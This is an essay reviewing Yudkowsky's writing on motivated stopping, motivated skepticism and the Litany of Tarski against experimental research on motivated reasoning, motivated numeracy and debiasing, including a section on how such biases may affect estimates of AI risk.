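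Yudkowsky's account predicts this, but there is also an innocent explanation. If people think a deficiency is rare, a bad result is more surprising than a good one and so deserves more checking. *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* (Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot, 2019) raises this problem about patients who seek second opinions, and uses a game designed to avoid it.

Their players watched televisions and telephones pass on a conveyor belt and judged whether they were in a television factory or a telephone factory. The two were equally likely, and 60% of the items in each were the factory's own product, the same odds as in the worked example. Players could watch as long as they liked, and earned points for a correct answer. They also had an "investment" in one type of factory, which gained them points whenever they were in that type and lost them points in the other, whatever they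 answered, so they gained nothing by giving the answer they hoped was true.

The 84 players in the analysis nevertheless watched fewer objects and settled for a smaller majority before deciding that they were in the good factory. They mistook 31% of the bad factories for good ones and 25% of the good factories for bad ones. A second study with 92 people showed the same pattern.

The bias was real but much smaller than in the worked example. Gesiarz and colleagues fitted a model in which belief moves between an unwelcome threshold at 0 and a welcome one at 1. An unbiased player would start at 0.5, and the players in the study started at 0.512. Someone who needs a lead of three for the welcome answer and eight for the unwelcome one would start at 0.73. The players' welcome answers were also about as accurate as their unwelcome ones. The stakes were tiny, with a hundred points worth one cent,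 so the bias may well be larger when the question is about people's health or marriage.

The model also needed a second bias to fit the data. Players' beliefs moved faster in the good factory, which Gesiarz and colleagues interpret as players giving more weight to welcome evidence. If they are right, this is the more serious bias, because someone who weighs evidence wrongly can't rely on collecting more of it to correct the error.

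Fear can reverse the pattern. *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions* (2021) reports a similar game played by people expecting a stressful social event. They needed weaker evidence than a control group to reach the unwelcome conclusion, and about the same evidence to reach the welcome one. Yudkowsky's warning signs would not cover an anxious person who accepts bad news and stops looking too soon.

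### Is this only confirmation bias?

When MinibearRex (2011) reposted *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* for discussion, a commenter called buybuydandavis asked, "Isn't this just another way of saying 'confirmation bias'?" The two overlap, since confirmation bias usually means favouring evidence for what one already believes, and people tend to believe what they would like to be true. But the players in the factory game knew that both factories were equally likely, so they began each round with only a preference and no earlier belief to confirm. *Hedonism as a motive for information search* (2023) likewise found that people chose information partly because it was pleasant, and that those who did ended up with rosier beliefs and more confidence in them.

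A 2002 experiment by Erica Dawson, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan separates the two more sharply. It used the Wason card puzzle, in which most people overlook the card that could refute the rule. Some participants tested a rule implying that people with their own personality type die young. They did far better than people testing a rule that didn't threaten them, because they wanted the rule to be false and so looked for the card that could refute it. Their motive worked against the usual confirmation bias. One of Yudkowsky's commenters had suggested making use of this kind of motive, since people will dig through obscure journals to save a pet theory but would never do so for fun.

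Confirmation bias is also mostly about which evidence people look for and how they interpret it. Yudkowsky's terms add a little to this by giving people something specific to check, namely when they stop looking.

### When more evidence is worth its cost

Yudkowsky argues that gathering more evidence takes time and money, even if asking for it seems virtuous, and that people can act on the evidence they have and change their minds later. He also tells people to think longer before settling on a conclusion. He sees no contradiction, because an hour's discussion is very different from waiting ten years for another $20 million study.

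If the wrong answer in the worked example would cost £1,000, stopping at 77% leaves an expected loss of about £229. Continuing until one answer leads by eight signs would cut that to £38 and take about 29 more signs on average. The extra search is worth it if each sign costs less than about £6.60. Reading a website costs less than that, but commissioning a survey usually costs much more.

One more sign would be worthless here, because it could at most cut the lead from three to two, which wouldn't change the person's answer. People can therefore talk themselves out of a worthwhile search by considering one small piece of evidence at a time.

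The calculation ignores which answer the person would prefer, but it takes into account that some mistakes are worse than others. A driver who wrongly decides that the brakes are sound risks far more than one who pays for an unnecessary repair, so the driver should demand more evidence before accepting the welcome answer. Similarly, Fisher thought it perfectly rational for a man who didn't much care for cigarettes to give them up as insurance, without waiting for proof. Some decisions are also hard to reverse, so Yudkowsky's advice to act now and change one's mind later suits choosing what to read better than buying a house.

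## Does learning about biases help, and what did Yudkowsky recommend?

Someone who has read about clever arguers and motivated stopping can easily find both in people they disagree with. Yudkowsky warned of this months before he wrote the other essays. In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, he recalls telling his mother that when experts say they are 99% confident, they are right only about 70% of the time. He hastily added that she should apply this to everyone, including herself, and not just to people she disagreed with. She was delighted and said she would use it all the time.

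A small calculation shows how much harm this could do. Suppose two experts disagree about a yes-or-no question, and each is 99% confident but deserves only 70%. Their opinions cancel out, so a listener who started at even odds should stay there. A listener who has never heard of overconfidence and accepts both experts' stated confidence will also stay at even odds. But a listener who corrects only the unwelcome expert ends up 98% sure of the welcome answer. If another independent expert joins the unwelcome side, the probability of the welcome answer should drop to 30%, but the selective listener is still 95% sure of it. The uninformed listener would now put it at 1%, which is also wrong but closer to 30%.

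An acquaintance of Yudkowsky's reasoned in this selective way. After learning that experts are overconfident, he said he preferred to assume that things would continue as they had in the past, then made a long and doubtful extrapolation of his own. Yudkowsky told him how clever people argue away evidence they dislike. The next time Yudkowsky said something unwelcome, the man sighed and accused him of being a sophisticated arguer, without pointing out a flaw in the argument. This was a Fully General Counterargument. Anyone can make the same accusation against any intelligent opponent, right or wrong, so it has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Naming a specific fact that the opponent had left out would have been evidence.

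Yudkowsky therefore tries never to mention overconfidence until he has explained motivated skepticism and "dysrationalia", the psychologist Keith Stanovich's word for poor reasoning by intelligent people. In one talk, he introduced biases with two simple fallacies and then spent thirty minutes on motivated reasoning, because he doubted that his listeners would hear the warning anywhere else. The rule sounds sensible, but the acquaintance's case gives it little support, because he used the warning itself against people he argued with.

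The essay claims that knowledge in general makes people more biased by helping them counter unwelcome arguments (the sophistication effect). It also claims that knowledge of biases in particular does this. Yudkowsky cites research for the first claim but only anecdotes for the second.

### Knowledge in general

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Taber and Lodge ran two experiments with 126 and 136 politics students. The students gave their views on affirmative action and gun control and took a 17-question quiz about politics. In one task they picked eight of sixteen hidden arguments to read, knowing only which organisation had supplied each one. In another they rated the strength of four arguments for a policy and four against it. Taber and Lodge repeatedly told them to set their feelings aside.

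The best-informed third of students picked arguments from their own side 70–75% of the time. They also spent longer on arguments they disagreed with, and the thoughts students listed in the second experiment suggest that they spent much of this time finding fault. After rating a balanced set of arguments on affirmative action, the best-informed students held views about 27% more extreme than before.

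The ratings are less consistent. The figures below measure how strongly students' own views predicted their ratings. A figure of 0 means that supporters and opponents rated the arguments alike.

| | Least informed third | Best informed third |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action, first experiment | −0.23 | 0.67 |
| Affirmative action, second experiment | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Gun control, first experiment | 0.69 | 0.63 |
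| Gun control, second experiment | 0.10 | 0.48 |

On gun control, Taber and Lodge found no sophistication effect in their first experiment and only a marginally significant one in their second. Each figure comes from 17 to 24 people. Yudkowsky writes that the paper confirmed all six of its predictions, which slightly overstates the evidence for this one. Taber and Lodge measured what students already knew and didn't teach them anything, so they could not show that learning about politics makes a person more biased.

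*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, 2013) reported a larger experiment on numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. The participants, 1,111 American adults, saw the results of an invented study. In one version, 223 people who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 people who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the cream's users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but the cream looks effective because 223 is the biggest number. Some participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

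Most people (59%) gave the wrong answer. Numerate people did better with the skin cream whatever their politics, but with the handgun ban they did better mainly when the right answer suited their side. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the data supported their politics than when it contradicted them. Among less numerate people the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues' explanation is close to motivated stopping. They say numerate people accepted the obvious reading when they liked it and did the arithmetic when they didn't.

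Those gaps differed by 20 points, plus or minus 16, so even this experiment left the size of the effect very uncertain. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, looked for the effect in 76 students and included 55 of them in the main analysis. They found about the same amount of bias in the more numerate students (25 points) as in the less numerate ones (26 points). They wrote that they had failed to replicate the effect, but that their sample might be too small.

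Kahan objected to the word "replicate". In emails reproduced in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), he complained that the study had far fewer people and too little variety in their politics and numeracy. Sloman agreed that more participants and more conservatives would have helped, but he stood by the published wording and pointed out that each student had solved several problems. Kahan was right about the sample size. By a rough scaling, 206 answers instead of 1,111 would widen his own margin of error from 16 points to about 37, too wide to detect a 20-point difference.

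That objection doesn't apply to Persson and colleagues' *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). They tested about 3,000 people and fixed their analysis in advance. People favoured answers that suited their politics, but numeracy did not generally increase this bias, and the exceptions didn't match the pattern Kahan had predicted. A footnote in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists three other studies that did not find such effects, plus a 2023 study that took account of complaints about the earlier replications and also found none.

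A few results remain mixed. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, tested 1,000 adults and found motivated numeracy when they sorted people by their earlier opinion of gun control, but not when they sorted them by political identity. They preregistered the study only after analysing the first 429 responses. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* reports that numerate people judged two invented studies more evenly, but the evidence on whether numeracy affected their bias towards their own side was inconclusive.

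Yudkowsky's claim that knowledge in general increases bias now looks too strong, but so does the opposite view, that educated people are safe from it. Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak concluded in 2013 that people's tendency to favour their own side was unrelated to their cognitive ability, at least when the task didn't make the conflict obvious.

### Knowledge of biases

On this question, readers most often bring up "Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot" (2012), by West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich. People have a bias blind spot when they think others are more biased than themselves. West and his colleagues described several classic biases to students and asked how prone they and other people were to each. Students with higher cognitive ability had blind spots at least as large as everyone else's, and students without a blind spot were no better than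 the rest at avoiding the biases.

This shows that intelligent people overrate their own immunity to bias, or at least that intelligence doesn't prevent people from doing so. It doesn't show that intelligent people are more biased. It also doesn't show that learning about biases does harm, because the researchers didn't compare people who had studied biases with people who hadn't. The blind spot itself may be partly an artefact of the questions. David Mandel and colleagues (2022) found it again in two experiments with 1,057 people and 18 biases, but the explanation that best fitted their results was that people asked to rate themselves and then others may assume the researcher expects two different answers.

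Trials of debiasing training come closer to testing Yudkowsky's claim, and their results are mostly encouraging. Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) had people play an educational game or watch a video about biases, including confirmation bias and the bias blind spot. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced it by at least 19% both times. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) gave similar training to 290 graduate students, some before and some after an unannounced business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Students trained before the case were 29% less likely than those trained afterwards to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the case's initial hypothesis.

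These results count against the simple reading of Yudkowsky's title, that telling people about biases usually makes their reasoning worse. They are weaker evidence about his mother's case, because she was looking forward to winning arguments, while the graduate students had no stake in whether an imaginary racing team entered a race. To test his worry directly, researchers would have to teach half of a group of partisans about overconfidence, show everyone experts from both sides, and see whether the trained half discounted only their opponents' experts. Such evidence is scarce, as Hans Korteling and colleagues found in a 2021 review that turned up just one adequate study of whether debiasing training carries over to different tasks and settings.

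### How small biases add up

Seth Herd (2026), in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, applies this literature to people who study the risks of advanced AI. Herd, a former neuroscientist who now works on AI safety, thinks expertise doesn't reliably increase or reduce bias, because it helps people both correct their conclusions and defend them. Most biases that psychologists measure are modest. For example, people typically rate evidence for conclusions they favor around 8–16% higher. But they also choose which evidence to read, which to remember, how to frame the question and whom to trust, and Herd argues that small biases at these stages multiply.

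Herd very roughly estimates that when 50% would be accurate, a typical thinker ends up at 86%, a very careful one at 58%, and a motivated one in an echo chamber at 97%. Herd calls the framing figures wild guesses and assumes that social influence roughly doubles each of the other biases. The typical figure is about 70% with only the three estimates that Herd took from experiments, which cover selecting, judging and remembering evidence.

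Herd's method is also doubtful because it treats reading about twice as much favourable evidence as unfavourable as a single likelihood ratio of 1.9, whereas the effect depends on how much a person reads. If each item has a ratio of 1.5, like the signs on the boxes, six favourable items and three unfavourable ones give odds of about 3.4 to 1, while twelve favourable and six unfavourable give about 11 to 1. Someone who reads widely but unevenly could therefore be worse off than Herd's table suggests.

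Framing is hard to measure, but Herd illustrates it by comparing two AI researchers who both reason carefully. Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, and put the chance at about 5%. Nate Soares listed three broad conditions that must all hold for things to go well, and put the chance of catastrophe above 90%. Someone who answered "60%" to every question on both lists would get a 5% chance of catastrophe from Carlsmith's and 78% from Soares's. Neither list is neutral, though the two men disagree about much more than how to arrange the questions.

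### Motive or a different starting point?

Andrew Little's "How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating" (2025) gives readers of Herd's essay a reason to be cautious about concluding that the other side is rationalizing. As Herd summarises it, Little proves that if observers know only what people believe after seeing the evidence, and have only a rough indicator of their motives, such as party membership, they can always explain those beliefs without any motive. An unbiased person with a different prior would have reached the same beliefs.

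For example, Ann and Bob both read a study suggesting that a handgun ban doesn't work, with a likelihood ratio of 3 against it working. Afterwards, both think there is a 50% chance that the ban works. Ann started at 75% and updated correctly. Bob started at 50%, disliked the study and ignored it. Nobody can tell them apart by asking what they think now. Asking them before they read the study would help, but Bob might still have had honest reasons to distrust the researchers.

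Taber and Lodge acknowledge a version of this problem. They accept that it can be reasonable to give a carefully formed opinion a lot of weight, and that a reader could replace "bias" with "skepticism" throughout their article. Better experiments assign the motive at random, as the factory game did with its investments. Herd describes a 2026 study by Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski, who falsely told people that their personalities matched a certain national character and put them on that country's "team". Even this weak loyalty had a small effect on their judgements. So motivated reasoning is real, but an outsider usually can't tell from an opinion alone whether a particular opponent is engaging in it. Evidence about the process, such as an easy check that the person refused to make, is much more useful.

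Yudkowsky's advice suits self-examination better than debate, because people know more about their own priors than about other people's and can at least ask themselves what would change their minds.

### Curiosity and the Litany of Tarski

Yudkowsky's main remedy is to want to know the answer. *The Meditation on Curiosity* begins with people who criticise their own beliefs because they think rationalists ought to. They answer a few objections, feel they have done their duty, and stop. They want to *have investigated*, much as some people want to be authors but don't want to write. Yudkowsky observes that they tend to finish with a probability high enough to justify their existing plans, but not so high that other rationalists would find it ridiculous.

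Curious people look where they are most likely to change their minds, or try a line of inquiry unlike their earlier ones, and they don't mind which way the answer moves. Someone investigating from duty tends to return to familiar arguments and test the belief where it is strongest. For example, a buyer who loves the old house might reread the glowing survey of its roof, whereas a curious buyer would inspect the cellar. Yudkowsky therefore suggests that people who are going over an old argument ask why they are thinking about it again.

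Yudkowsky admits that people can't make themselves curious by deciding to, just as they can't will a cold foot to feel warm. People who investigate only out of duty can look for points that really puzzle them and possibilities they flinch from. He thinks remembering conservation of expected evidence may also help keep them interested.

The Litany of Tarski is for moments when someone badly wants a particular answer. Dixon-Luinenburg, Gyrodiot and Aaron, in *Litany of Tarski*, describe it as a template for any statement, named after Alfred Tarski, the logician who tried to define truth. In Yudkowsky's example, a person who hopes that a locked box contains a diamond says that they want to believe this only if it is true. The last line is "Let me not become attached to beliefs I may not want."

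After reciting the lines, the person should imagine that the box is empty and consider what they would gain by knowing this and lose by believing otherwise. The driver with squealing brakes would picture worn-out brakes and compare a repair bill with a crash. This directs the driver's attention to the possibility they have been avoiding. It also separates the bad news from the belief in it, because the brakes are already either worn or sound, and refusing to believe that they are worn won't save the driver any money.

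The exercise works less well when a false belief is useful. Kahan and colleagues argue that an ordinary person's opinion on gun control barely affects crime or policy, but that people can lose friends, trust and even work if they hold an opinion their peers reject. Someone in that position who honestly pictured the advantages of accuracy might find very few. The litany can remind people that they value the truth, but it doesn't remove their reasons for valuing something else more.

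There appear to be no trials of the litany, so the evidence about it is indirect. Telling people to be fair seems to have little effect. Taber and Lodge's students remained biased despite repeated instructions, although the study had no group without instructions, so we can't tell how much they helped. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston compared two instructions for people judging research on the death penalty. Asking them to be objective did little, but asking them to consider whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite reduced the bias considerably. Ballarini and Sloman got a similar result by showing students the competing interpretations of the data before they answered. The gap between welcome and unwelcome problems fell from 25 points to 3 among the more numerate students and from 26 to 11 among the less numerate, although the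 less numerate also got more answers wrong.

Wanting to be right seems to help. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2023) paid Americans for correctly judging whether political headlines were true, which reduced partisan bias by about 30%. Kahan and another group of colleagues reported in 2017 that people who were more curious about science were more willing to read surprising articles that contradicted their political side. But the payments gave people an incentive, and the curious people were already curious, so neither study shows that a few memorised lines can make anyone want the truth. The best-supported part of Yudkowsky's exercise comes after the recitation, when the person pictures the empty box.
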